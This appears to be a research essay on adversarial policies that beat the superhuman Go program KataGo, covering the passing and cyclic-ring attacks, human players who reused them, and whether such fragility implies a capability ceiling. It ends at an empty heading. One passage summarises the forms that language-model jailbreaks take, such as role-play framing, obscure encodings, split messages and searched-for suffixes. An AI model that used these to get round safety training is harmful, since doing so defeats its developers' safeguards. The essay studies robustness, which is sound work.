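# Whether the Adversarial Vulnerability of Superhuman Systems Implies a Capability Ceiling

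## Background: Go programs, adversarial opponents and jailbreaks

KataGo is an open-source program that plays the board game Go far better than any human professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The researchers then ran their program on a public Go server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and settled at around 17 kyu, a novice's rank. A team member who was a novice at Go also beat the researchers' program.

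KataGo, a program that no professional could expect to beat on even terms, loses to an opponent that most amateurs can beat. This may mean that KataGo never understood the game and that systems like it will eventually stop improving. It may also be that a system can keep getting stronger despite such a weakness. The weakness has persisted. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) used a variant of the same strategy to beat KataGo's May 2024 network in more than half of their games. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, raise the same question, because people keep finding prompts that get around the models' safety training even as the models grow more capable.

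### The Go that matters here

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins. A player controls the intersections their stones occupy and the empty ones their stones surround.

Stones of one colour that touch along the grid lines form a connected group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group is removed from the board. Most rule sets forbid a player to place a stone where it would have no liberties, unless the move captures something. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is alive, meaning it cannot be captured, because the opponent would have to fill both eyes at once and cannot legally fill either one first. A group that can neither make two eyes nor connect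 to a living group is, with rare exceptions, dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

In the position below, X is Black, O is White, and *a* marks an empty point.

```
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  .  O  O  O  O  .  .
.  O  X  X  X  X  O  .
.  O  X  O  a  X  O  .
.  O  X  X  X  X  O  .
.  .  O  O  O  O  .  .
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
```

Black's ten stones form a cyclic group, which is a set of connected stones that makes a closed ring around other stones. The ring's only liberty is *a*, and White can capture all ten stones by playing there. Moving first does not save Black. Black can play at *a* and capture the white stone inside, but then the group's only liberty is the point where that stone stood, and White can play there and capture all eleven. If the white stone at the right-hand end of the middle row were missing and Black moved first, Black could extend through the gap towards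 the open board, and the fight would continue.

KataGo's losses have this shape on a larger scale. The project page *Adversarial policies in Go* explains that the attacker first forms a group for KataGo to surround, then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. Groups in ordinary games tend to branch like trees, and large rings are very rare.

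When two Go players differ in strength, the weaker one starts with extra stones on the board, called handicap stones. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional with nine handicap stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine.

### How KataGo picks a move

Game programs have long paired a search that looks ahead through possible moves with an evaluation function that scores the positions it reaches (Plaat, *Learning to Play*, 2020). For years, Go programs built this way reached only strong amateur level. Then DeepMind's AlphaGo combined neural networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a randomised form of look-ahead, and in March 2016 it beat the top professional Lee Sedol four games to one. KataGo builds on AlphaGo's later, self-taught successors.

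Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes KataGo's design. A neural network takes in the board and produces, among other things, a policy (a probability for each legal move, high where the move is likely to be good) and a value (an estimate of who will win). The search then grows a tree of continuations one position at a time. Each step starts from the current position and walks down the tree, at every fork taking the move *c* with the highest score:

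$$V(c) + 1.1 \times P(c) \times \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(c)}$$

Here *V(c)* is the average value of the positions the search has examined beyond that move, *P(c)* is the policy's probability for it, *n(c)* is the number of times the search has gone through it, and *N* is the total of those counts at the fork. When the search reaches a position that isn't in the tree yet, the program adds it, uses the network to estimate its value and updates the averages. Each such step is called a visit. After a set number of visits, KataGo plays roughly the move that the search went through most often.

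The second term directs the search towards moves that have a high probability under the policy but few visits so far. After 100 visits to a position, an untried move with a probability of 0.1 gets a bonus of 1.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 1.1. An untried move with a probability of 0.001 gets only 0.011, so the search may not try it for a very long time. The network therefore guides the search and also evaluates the position at the end of each line. The search has no other way to evaluate a position unless the game is over.

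Wang and colleagues estimated that the network they attacked plays like a weak professional without search and is superhuman beyond about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, they estimated it to be over 600 points above the top-ranked human on the Elo scale, where a gap of that size means winning about 97 games in 100. Strength in ordinary play rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of visits, so each doubling adds a similar number of points.

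KataGo learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves and using no human games. After each batch of games, the training procedure adjusted the policy towards the moves the search had favoured and the value towards the actual results. The network plays better with search than without it, so it always has a somewhat stronger player to imitate, and as the network improves, so does the search. Wu also added random noise to the policy's probabilities at the start of each search to help the program discover moves it would otherwise ignore. His main run took 19 days and 4.2 million games. The later network that Wang and colleagues attacked was trained on about 57 million games.

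### Why self-play looked safe

Average-case performance, which Elo ratings measure, is how well a system does against the opponents or inputs it ordinarily meets. Worst-case robustness is how well it does against opponents or inputs chosen to make it fail.

In Go, there was good reason to expect robustness to increase with strength. In self-play, a program's opponent is always exactly as strong as it is and exploits every mistake it can find, so a bad habit should lose games until training removes it. Theory also supports this expectation. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a player at least the value of the game, which is the payoff from best play by both sides, whatever the opponent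 does.

Exploitability measures how far a fixed strategy falls short of that guarantee. Write *u(r, s)* for the expected payoff of an opponent who plays *r* against the fixed strategy *s*, and *v* for the value of the game to that opponent. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(s) = \max_r u(r, s) - v$$

Take rock-paper-scissors, with +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The value is 0, because each player can guarantee an even result by playing every move a third of the time. Now suppose that a player picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. The opponent's options look like this:

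| Opponent plays | Against rock (½) | Against paper (¼) | Against scissors (¼) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | +¼ |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −¼ |

The best response is to play paper every time, and the exploitability is ¼ − 0 = ¼. Against people who always play scissors (the last row), the rock-heavy player gains a quarter of a point per game. If it played only them, it would have an excellent record that didn't reveal its weakness to paper.

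Rock-paper-scissors also shows how self-play can go wrong. A learner that always switches to the best reply to its latest self moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each version beats the previous one but is just as exploitable. This happens because the game is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. One idealised remedy is to reply to the average of all past play, which in rock-paper-scissors settles at a third for each move. But *ApproxED* (2023), a paper on finding equilibria in games with continuous choices, reports that earlier practical techniques usually cycle or diverge.

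Go was supposed to be mostly free of this problem at the top. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and others from 2020 that real-world games become more transitive as skill rises, so that cycles common among beginners should fade among experts. Their own result is a cycle that includes a superhuman player. The attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the attacking program. (This is a little awkward for the strength estimates above, which chain together results between different programs on the assumption that strength is transitive.)

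They also use the cycle to decide what counts as an attack. An adversarial policy is a playing strategy trained to beat one particular opponent rather than to play well. Its losses to amateurs are the evidence that it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness. A better Go program or a deeper search could in principle beat KataGo too, but that would show only that KataGo is not perfect.

The convergence proofs describe idealised learners, so they do not rule out such a weakness in a real program like KataGo. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so a network trained on 57 million games must handle nearly all of them by their resemblance to positions in those games. If neither copy of the program ever plays into a certain kind of position, self-play cannot correct the network's mistakes there, because they never affect the result of a game.

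Nobody can compute exactly how exploitable KataGo is. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues explain in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020) that finding the exact best response requires searching the whole game tree, which is infeasible in large games. They instead use search and reinforcement learning (learning from the results of play) to train an opponent that approximates the best response. An opponent trained this way learned to exploit a copy of AlphaZero, one of AlphaGo's successors. The opponent's results give a lower bound on exploitability. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, and the attacker plays each colour half the time, the value of the game is 0 by symmetry. An attacker that wins 75% of its games then averages 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, so the exploitability is at least 0.5 out of a possible 1. An attacker's failure is much weaker evidence that a system is hard to exploit, because a better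 attacker might succeed.

### Adversarial examples and jailbreaks

The idea of attacking KataGo came from image recognition. An image classifier assigns a label to a picture, and an adversarial example is a picture deliberately altered to make the classifier get the label wrong, typically by a change too slight for a person to notice. The attacker usually works out how each pixel affects the classifier's score for the correct label, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers that score. Ordinary test accuracy measures average-case performance, while worst-case performance depends on whether any alteration within a set size limit can change the label. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the classifier is trained on such pictures with the correct labels. Wang and colleagues point out that this works to some degree for images, and that one might have hoped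 self-play would do the same in Go, since each copy of the program would supply hard cases for the other. Their attacker had less freedom than someone who edits pixels, because it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The counterpart in language models is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or filtered it to refuse. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help in building a weapon, and often add filters that screen inputs and outputs. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a story or a role for the model to play. Others put it in code or an obscure language, spread it over several harmless-looking messages, or attach a string of characters that an automated search has found to work. Jailbreaks differ from KataGo's losses in what they can show about competence, because a jailbroken model fails to refuse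 but may carry out the forbidden request extremely well. When KataGo loses its ring, it fails at winning games of Go, which is what it was trained to do.

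## How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

Wang and colleagues trained two attacking programs that beat KataGo. One got KataGo to pass too early, until a hard-coded rule stopped it. The other captures a large ring of KataGo's stones. It wins even when KataGo searches far more deeply than beating professionals requires, and people have since learned to use this attack themselves.

### How the attacking programs learned

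Both programs had what the researchers call gray-box access. They could give KataGo's network any position and read its policy and value, but they couldn't read its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this much access, and anyone can download KataGo. The researchers kept KataGo fixed, so it never learned from its losses.

The researchers trained a new network through what they call victim-play instead of self-play. It played against a frozen KataGo and learned only from its own turns, because learning from KataGo's turns would have taught it to imitate KataGo. The new network was small, and one evaluation took about a fiftieth of the computation that KataGo's network needed.

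The attacking program also searches before it moves, usually with 600 visits. KataGo's own search models the opponent as choosing moves the way KataGo would. That works in self-play, but an attacker needs to predict KataGo's actual moves, including its mistakes, so the researchers changed how the search selects moves. On the attacker's turn, the search takes the move with the highest score, using nearly the same formula as KataGo. On KataGo's turn, it runs KataGo's network on the position and draws a move at random according to the policy's probabilities. If the policy gives a blunder a probability of 0.9, about nine in ten of the search's passes through that position follow the blunder, which shows what the attacker could gain from it.

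This closely predicts a KataGo that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches. The researchers also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of KataGo's turns in the tree. Against a KataGo with 4,096 visits, that would require roughly 600 × 4,096, or 2.5 million, network evaluations per move. They used the first version, which needs less computation, for their main results.

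The attacking network started from random weights, partly because gray-box access rules out copying KataGo's and partly so that it would learn to find weaknesses instead of just becoming a stronger Go player. But a random network loses almost every game to KataGo, so it has almost no wins to learn from. The researchers reused KataGo's training code, which helps a little because the code also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end, so it can learn something about Go even from games it loses.

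The researchers also trained the attacking program on a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, and the attacking program first played against an early, weak one. Each time it won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network, up to the strongest one that had a reliable rating. For the cyclic attack, the researchers then increased that network's search in stages, from 2 visits per move to 131,072, and required a 75% win rate before each increase.

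Besides the win rate, the researchers tracked how much computation each attack took, since simply training another KataGo for longer would not count.

### The passing attack

The first program trained only against versions of KataGo that played without search. Its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's, and it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the strongest of these versions.

In the researchers' example game, the attacker holds one corner securely and has stones scattered through the much larger area KataGo controls. A human player would call those scattered stones dead. KataGo passes, the attacker passes too, and two passes in a row end the game.

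KataGo then loses on the scoring. The games used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply without judging whether stones are dead. Under these rules, an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour, so a single white stone inside a black area of 100 points can leave 99 empty points that count for nobody. The researchers' version removed such stones if the surrounding groups were "pass-alive", meaning that the opponent couldn't capture them even if their owner never moved again. KataGo needed to keep playing until its area was safe under these rules, but it passed too soon. It passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. After its last move before passing, its network predicted a win by about 135 points on average, although it was one pass away from losing by about 86.

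The first draft of the paper, from November 2022, contained only this attack. According to the discussion page *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), some Go players dismissed it as a scoring technicality because it seemed to rely on quirks of one ruleset. When people finish a game, they agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under that procedure, KataGo's pass, which the researchers considered a blunder, would have been sensible, and KataGo would have won easily.

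Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo lost under one of the many rulesets it had trained on, and that this ruleset was at least as common in training as any other. The network receives the rules as part of its input, and they had switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass in a more human way. This is a good answer to the charge that they rigged the test, but it doesn't show that KataGo misjudged anything most Go players would care about, since it was winning by human standards.

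The attack was also easy to stop. With 8 visits, KataGo won about 85% of its games against the version of the attacker's search that used less compute. The version that used more compute still beat KataGo in 88% of games at 8 visits, but in only 8% at 16 visits. Without search, KataGo's network was in any case easy to trick this way. A program that played random legal moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games against the network when playing as White.

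The researchers then added a rule to KataGo's code that forbids it from passing while it has any legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The attacking program lost all 1,000 games against the patched KataGo. In ordinary play, the patched version was nearly as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits.

The patch also created a new weakness. In a standoff called a seki, whichever player moves first loses their stones, so both should leave it alone. In one position with a seki, the original KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched one has to move, loses its stones and ends up 25.5 points behind. The researchers trained another attacking program, which learned to set up this situation repeatedly. It beat the patched KataGo but lost to the original.

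### The cyclic attack

The researchers ran the same training against the patched KataGo. It took about a million games and 14% as much computation as KataGo's training. Most of that computation went to the later stages, where KataGo's deep searches required a lot of computation per game. A version from a little over halfway through, which had used 7.6% as much computation as KataGo's training, already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

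The attacking program first won from positions where an early KataGo network misjudged how many liberties a group had. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating the strongest network when that network played without search. It surrounded a big group with stones that KataGo could have captured at any moment, until the group ran out of liberties. This almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. The program switched mostly to rings at around 270 million steps, but it had little success against search until nearly 500 million. By then it had learned to make the capture unavoidable several moves before it happened, which makes the danger harder for a search to find in time.

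During this training, an early and much weaker KataGo network became harder to beat than the strong ones. The researchers' Go expert thinks this is because the early network, like human beginners, makes many unnecessary defensive moves when it is ahead, and some happen to save the group. The early network wasn't robust in general, since the attacking program had beaten it by other means at the start. But the finished attack works poorly against it and almost perfectly against its stronger successors.

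#### A game, move by move

FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the authors worked, goes through a typical game in its *Game analysis*. A patched KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move.

The attacker plays poor moves from the start, and by move 9 KataGo's estimated chance of winning is over 90%. A strong human would also have a large advantage from there. At move 20 the attacker starts building a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board, where they would normally be considered dead. Elsewhere it stays close to the edges and leaves the centre to KataGo.

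From move 74, the attacker uses the square to set up an encirclement. KataGo's stones around the square join into a ring, and over the next hundred or so moves the attacker surrounds the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo can save the ring with simple moves and win by a huge margin. The analysis suggests even someone who has played for only a few months might find these moves. KataGo doesn't play them, and after move 189 nothing can save the ring. The game goes on for another 109 moves, and the attacker wins by 83.5 points.

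In most of the games that the attacker wins, KataGo's estimate of its chances of winning stays above 99% for most of the game and then collapses, often only one move before the capture. Sometimes it swings back and forth first. In another game that FAR AI analyses, played at 4,096 visits, the estimate was 91% at move 248, below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The attacker captured the ring on move 273.

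The attacker gives away most of the board to build its trap, so it tends to win or lose by a lot. In the sample games at ten million visits in FAR AI's *Cyclic attack*, it wins by 89.5 to 167.5 points and loses by 127.5 and 282.5. The researchers also looked at ten games it lost. In all ten, it had got KataGo to build a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, and in four it missed a chance to capture the ring.

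#### Win rates

The table gives the results against the strongest KataGo network without the patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

Against the patched KataGo, the attacker won all 1,048 games without search and 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) at 4,096 visits.

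More search clearly helps KataGo, but even at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, it lost most of its games to a program searching 600 positions. The figures for one million and ten million visits are based on 50 games each, so each could be off by 10 percentage points or more, and the gap between them may be due to chance.

The objection about scoring doesn't apply to these games. The patched KataGo cannot pass early, and the researchers checked that none of the attacker's wins against it when it played without search came from the passing trick. The attacker wins by capturing KataGo's stones during play, and captured stones are lost under any rules of Go. The patch didn't cause the weakness either, since the attack works at least as well on the original.

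### How strong the beaten KataGo was

KataGo's network has never played a formal match against top professionals at these settings, so Wang and colleagues estimated its strength indirectly. They started from ELF OpenGo, another Go program, which had won all 20 games against four professionals ranked among the world's top 30. They inferred that ELF would beat the strongest living player at least 90% of the time. That player had an Elo rating of 3845, so ELF's rating would be at least 4245. A later version of ELF was about 150 points stronger, at 4395.

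The best network from the original KataGo paper was about as strong as that later ELF, so the researchers gave it the same rating at ELF's 80,000 visits per move. Cutting its search to 1,600 visits costs it about 834 points. At that level it still beat the newer network they attacked, playing without search, in all but 27 of 3,200 games, a gap of about 823 points. The newer network's rating without search is therefore

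$$4395 - 834 - 823 = 2738$$

which is the level of a weak professional. They then measured how much the same network gains from search. At 512 visits it gains 1762 points, which puts it at 4500, or 655 above the top human.

The 90% figure is an assumption. Winning 20 out of 20 games supports a win rate of only about 83% or higher at the usual confidence level. Using 83% would lower the final rating by around 120 points, but KataGo would still be more than 500 points ahead. The chain of comparisons also assumes that strength is transitive, but it uses ordinary games between programs designed to play well, and the margin is large. The table also uses 4,096 visits, eight times the 512 in this estimate.

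Slightly older versions of the network, playing without search, ranked alongside some of Europe's hundred best players on KGS, a public Go server. This is a more direct check of the network's strength, but server ranks are only a rough guide, because people play less seriously online and can replay a bot until they find its weaknesses.

### Other Go programs

The researchers tested whether the weakness was peculiar to KataGo's training run by running the cyclic attacker, with no further training, against two other programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs played at superhuman settings, strong enough to win most games against KataGo at 128 visits.

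Even these low win rates are significant, because a player of the attacker's general strength should practically never beat either program. In a comment on the blog post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, the paper's lead author, calculates that someone who won 3.5% of their games against the world's top player would rank in the world's top 250. The attacking program, by contrast, loses to novices. Wang adds that its wins over the other two programs came from the same ring captures. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves when it was playing a different program.

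David Wu, KataGo's creator, gives a reason for the low rates in another comment there. He put ring positions into Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo, and all of them misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo does. Wu traces the shared error to the type of neural network these programs use. But the programs choose different moves. The attacker had learned the particular sequences that lead KataGo into a ring, and another program may depart from those sequences without detecting the danger. If he is right, the win rates understate how widespread the weakness is. The human results support him, since a person can adjust to a new opponent during a game.

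### People who used the attack

Press reports and forum posts call several of the people involved "amateurs", but they differ greatly in strength. Amateur ranks run from about 30 kyu for a beginner up to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan up to about 7 dan, and each step is worth roughly one handicap stone.

Tony Wang is the novice on the team who beat the attacking programs at ordinary Go. FAR AI's *Human games* records that he beat the cyclic attacker twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing attacker twice, by over 250 points each time. He did not play KataGo in these games.

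Kellin Pelrine, the researchers' Go expert, beat KataGo in 2022, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023). He studied the attacker's games beforehand and played without a computer's help. Pelrine is a 6-dan amateur, which the Financial Times describes as one level below the top amateur ranking, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* compares that to an international master in chess. Few amateurs are that strong, but he would still have no realistic chance against KataGo in an ordinary game.

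| Pelrine's opponent | Result |
|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo-based bot ranked 9 dan on KGS | Won 14 of 15 |
| JBXKata005 with 3, 5 and 9 handicap stones | Won each time |
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Won |
| Leela Zero, 4,096 visits | Won 6 of 9 |

JBXKata005 was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time, and its operator had no connection with the researchers. In the one even game Pelrine lost to it, he captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

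In the nine-stone game, the bot's head start would normally have been decisive, but it made Pelrine's first step only slightly harder. The bot's stones surrounded his inner group from the start, and he had the group in place by move 38. By move 141 he had closed a loose circle around the bot's ring, with so many gaps that the bot could easily have saved itself by making a living group inside or capturing some of his stones. It did neither, and by move 227 he had captured the ring, and the bot resigned.

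Pelrine follows the program's method. While he builds the trap, he has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win him the game.

Wang and colleagues list independent human wins with the same trick against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. Nick Sibicky, a Go teacher with a popular YouTube channel, demonstrated it in a video in April 2023. According to Tony Wang, someone on the Chinese video site Bilibili also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo while giving it a nine-stone handicap.

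The weakest player with a reported success is a 5-kyu, a middling club player perhaps ten ranks below Pelrine. The report comes up in RobertJasiek's forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023), where another member links to an earlier discussion, *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo With One Simple Trick*. In that discussion, a player posts a win against a KataGo bot limited to 50 playouts (search steps, much like visits), which is probably the reported game. The win doesn't show that a 5-kyu player can beat a superhuman program, because 50 is below the 128 at which the researchers call KataGo superhuman, but even at 50 playouts the bot should be much stronger than a 5-kyu player.

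One commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objects that humans didn't really beat KataGo, because a computer found the strategy using a sizeable fraction of KataGo's own training budget. The post's author replies that chess players routinely prepare with computers, and nobody credits the computer with the win. Who gets the credit matters little for what KataGo can and can't do, but the objection is right that finding the attack was much harder than using it. People had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. Wu recalls in RobertJasiek's thread that he noticed in about 2020 or 2021 that Go programs misjudge rings. But rings are rare in normal games, and until the attacking program did it, nobody knew that an opponent could make KataGo build one almost every time.

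## The argument from fragility to a capability ceiling

An amateur's wins over KataGo suggest that this kind of AI has a limit. The limit could be on how strong the systems become, how hard they are to exploit, or what people can safely use them for. Evidence for one of these limits may be irrelevant to the others.

### Three kinds of ceiling

A performance ceiling is the highest average-case performance that a given way of building systems can reach. If KataGo's design had one, its rating against ordinary opponents would level off no matter how long its developers kept training it. A robustness ceiling is the same kind of limit on worst-case robustness. If KataGo's design had a robustness ceiling, its rating could keep rising for years, but someone with enough computing power could still train an attacker to beat each new version. A use ceiling is a limit on the tasks that people can trust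 a system with, whatever its average-case performance.

The limit that fragility places on a system's use depends on the task. In *go lives*, Lantz interviews Nate Morse, an American Go teacher, who says players study with KataGo even though they know it makes mistakes. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, sometimes points out what he thinks are KataGo's errors when he comments on his own games. An occasional wrong evaluation does him little harm. But the same program would be a poor choice to play for a large prize against strangers who could practise against their own copy of it.

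Each ceiling could apply to a single training recipe or to deep learning as a whole, meaning any method that trains many-layered neural networks on data. KataGo's recipe, for example, combines self-play, tree search and a particular type of network. A ceiling on that recipe would matter much less than a ceiling on deep learning, because developers could change the recipe.

The Go evidence is mostly about the AlphaZero approach. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo misjudge rings as KataGo does, but all three programs follow nearly the same design, so they are closer to one piece of evidence about deep learning than to three. Gleave and colleagues note that a team at DeepMind had found a different way to beat a copy of AlphaZero that played at the level of a human expert. They consider the two results together strong evidence that the AlphaZero approach is "intrinsically vulnerable". If nobody can train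 that vulnerability away, the approach has a robustness ceiling. Extending the claim to deep learning in general would require finding the same pattern in systems that work quite differently, such as image classifiers and language models.

### The four premises

The argument for a performance ceiling has four premises:

1. The weakness persists as systems improve.
2. It shows that the systems lack a concept that their success seemed to require.
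3. More development of the same kind will not supply the concept.
4. Without the concept, average-case performance must eventually stop rising.

For KataGo, the missing concept would be something like what makes a group of stones alive or dead, which beginners learn early. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* describes once being "utterly certain" that AlphaGo and its successors would learn such concepts robustly, since Go has so few of them. KataGo instead learned something similar that works in ordinary play but fails under attack.

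The conclusion follows from premises 2, 3 and 4. Premise 1 is the evidence for premises 2 and 3. If a weakness survives several generations of improvement, it is more likely that something basic is missing and that further improvements of the same kind won't supply it.

The argument for a robustness ceiling needs only premise 1 and a version of premise 3, that more development of the same kind will not remove the weakness. It does not need the claim that the network lacks a concept. A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* imagines how this could happen. Suppose a network cannot recognise rings in general, and an attacker learns to build them in the top left corner. With enough training against the attacker, the network learns to defend against rings there. The attacker switches to the top right, the network learns to defend that corner but forgets about the top left, and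 the cycle continues around the board indefinitely. Such a network would never become robust, but its results against ordinary opponents need not get worse.

A use ceiling requires even less. As long as the weakness exists, people shouldn't trust the system with a task where an opponent could exploit it and a loss would be serious. Premise 3 affects only how long that limit lasts.

Premise 3 is hard to assess because "the weakness" could mean one kind of position or a large family of them. The post describes both possibilities. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that adversarial training could remove. Or it might have so many errors that someone could always train a new attacker, no matter how many the developers fixed. Morse believes that many errors exist but thinks each would be short-lived, because the developers would train KataGo on those positions and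 end up with a stronger program. Wu, KataGo's creator, is less optimistic in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. He says that after training on added examples, KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the groups in a fight can differ in so many ways that some combination will still produce a mistake. Morse and Wu could both be right, in which case the developers could fix every error that anyone found and KataGo would still be exploitable.

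Only the performance ceiling needs premise 4, and the evidence for premise 1 counts against premise 4. Evidence that a weakness persists as systems improve has to come from systems that improved while they had it. KataGo became stronger than any professional without the concept, so success at that level didn't require it. Someone could still hold that the next level does require it, but they would need a reason beyond the blunder to put the ceiling there.

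In Go, the missing concept probably matters very little to ordinary play. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons come up in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary games. Even if KataGo lost every one of those games, a complete fix would raise its win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point. Wu suspects that training hadn't fixed the problem because a method that handled rings correctly would use more of the network's capacity and hardly ever win an extra game. If he is right, KataGo lacks the concept because it didn't need it to perform well on average. This may not carry over to other systems, since a driverless car might lack a concept that it needs every day.

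### What exploiters do to an average

How much a weakness lowers average-case performance depends on how often the system meets someone who can exploit it. Suppose a program wins 99% of its games against ordinary opponents and 3% against exploiters. These rates are assumptions, although 3% is about what KataGo managed against the cyclic attack of Wang and colleagues. If a fraction *q* of the program's opponents are exploiters, its overall win rate is

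$$0.99 \times (1 - q) + 0.03 \times q = 0.99 - 0.96q$$

| Share of exploiters among opponents | Overall win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99% |
| One in a thousand | 98.9% |
| One in ten | 89.4% |
| Half | 51% |
| All | 3% |

If one opponent in a thousand is an exploiter, the win rate falls by about a tenth of a percentage point. A test of 1,000 games wouldn't detect this, because chance alone often changes the result by several times as much.

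Now suppose the developers halve the program's losses to ordinary opponents, so that it beats them 99.5% of the time, but don't fix the weakness. With one exploiter in a thousand opponents, the overall win rate rises from 98.9% to 99.4%, while the win rate against exploiters stays at 3%. Average-case performance has improved without any change in worst-case robustness, which premise 4 would eventually rule out.

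The share of exploiters can change while the program stays the same. For KataGo it was practically zero until late 2022, when the researchers published their attack and people began to learn it. Where exploiters can make money by winning, their share should keep growing until the developers fix the weakness or the owners withdraw the program. The program's average results could then fall a long way even if it still played ordinary opponents just as well. That would be a use ceiling, but it could easily look like a performance ceiling to someone who saw only the overall win rate.

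### What critics and researchers concluded

The people below all commented on the Go results, and none of them predicted on that basis that such systems would stop improving. They disagree mainly about how much the blunder shows about understanding.

*David beats Go-liath*, Gary Marcus's response to the Financial Times report of Pelrine's wins, goes furthest. Marcus, a scientist and author known for his scepticism about current AI, writes that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo deeply understood Go or relied partly on massive amounts of data. He takes the wins as a reminder that nobody can be sure such systems will extend what they have learned to new circumstances, and he compares the wins to the problems of driverless cars and chatbots. He adds that the "deep" in deep learning refers to the number of layers in a network and doesn't entail "conceptual depth". This amounts to premise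 2 for deep learning as a whole. If nobody can tell when a system will fail to generalise, a use ceiling follows for any task where such a failure would be serious. Marcus doesn't claim in the post that average-case performance will level off.

One of Marcus's readers comes closer to such a claim in a comment, comparing neural networks to the expert systems of the last century, which applied rules written by people and failed when no rule fitted the situation. The reader thinks deep learning "only optimizes", and that this is the opposite of generalising. If that were true, progress would have to stop wherever the training examples ran out. But almost every position KataGo meets after the opening is new to it, and it usually plays those positions better than any professional. It generalises extremely well in most of the game but badly with rings, and anyone arguing for a stall would have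 to explain why the rings are a better guide to its future than the rest.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper by Wang and colleagues, told the Financial Times that people had been "far too hasty to ascribe superhuman levels of intelligence to machines", a remark Marcus quotes. Russell was judging how people described existing systems, and his judgement is compatible with rapid progress, slow progress or none.

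Gleave and colleagues, several of whom wrote the paper, reject a different but common prediction, that adversarial weaknesses would disappear once systems became capable enough. The Go result shows that this needn't happen. They write that worst-case robustness "is lagging behind average-case capabilities", and they advise against using AI in any security-critical setting for now, which is a limit on its use rather than its capabilities. They also worry that "transformative AI systems of the future" might have similar weaknesses, a worry that makes sense only if capabilities keep rising.

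By July 2024, the researchers had tested three defences for Go programs, and new attackers had beaten all of them. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?*, Gleave concludes that these vulnerabilities "will be difficult to eliminate". If researchers can't solve the problem in a domain as simple as Go, he sees little prospect of fixing jailbreaks in the near term. This is close to claiming a robustness ceiling, though he limits the claim to the near term.

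In the same article, Huan Zhang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, says the results might "superficially suggest" that humans will keep important cognitive advantages over AI for some time. He thinks the more important lesson is that people do not fully understand the AI systems they build.

Wu grants premise 1, and premises 2 and 3 at least in part. He tells Go Magic that the ring problem remains unsolved as a matter of fundamental research. Even people find some ring shapes confusing at first, he says, but they usually grasp the idea after a few examples. A network seems to need examples of nearly every variation, and even then it gets only most cases right. But Wu doesn't conclude that KataGo will stop getting stronger, and nothing he grants implies that it will.

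### Whether KataGo counts as superhuman

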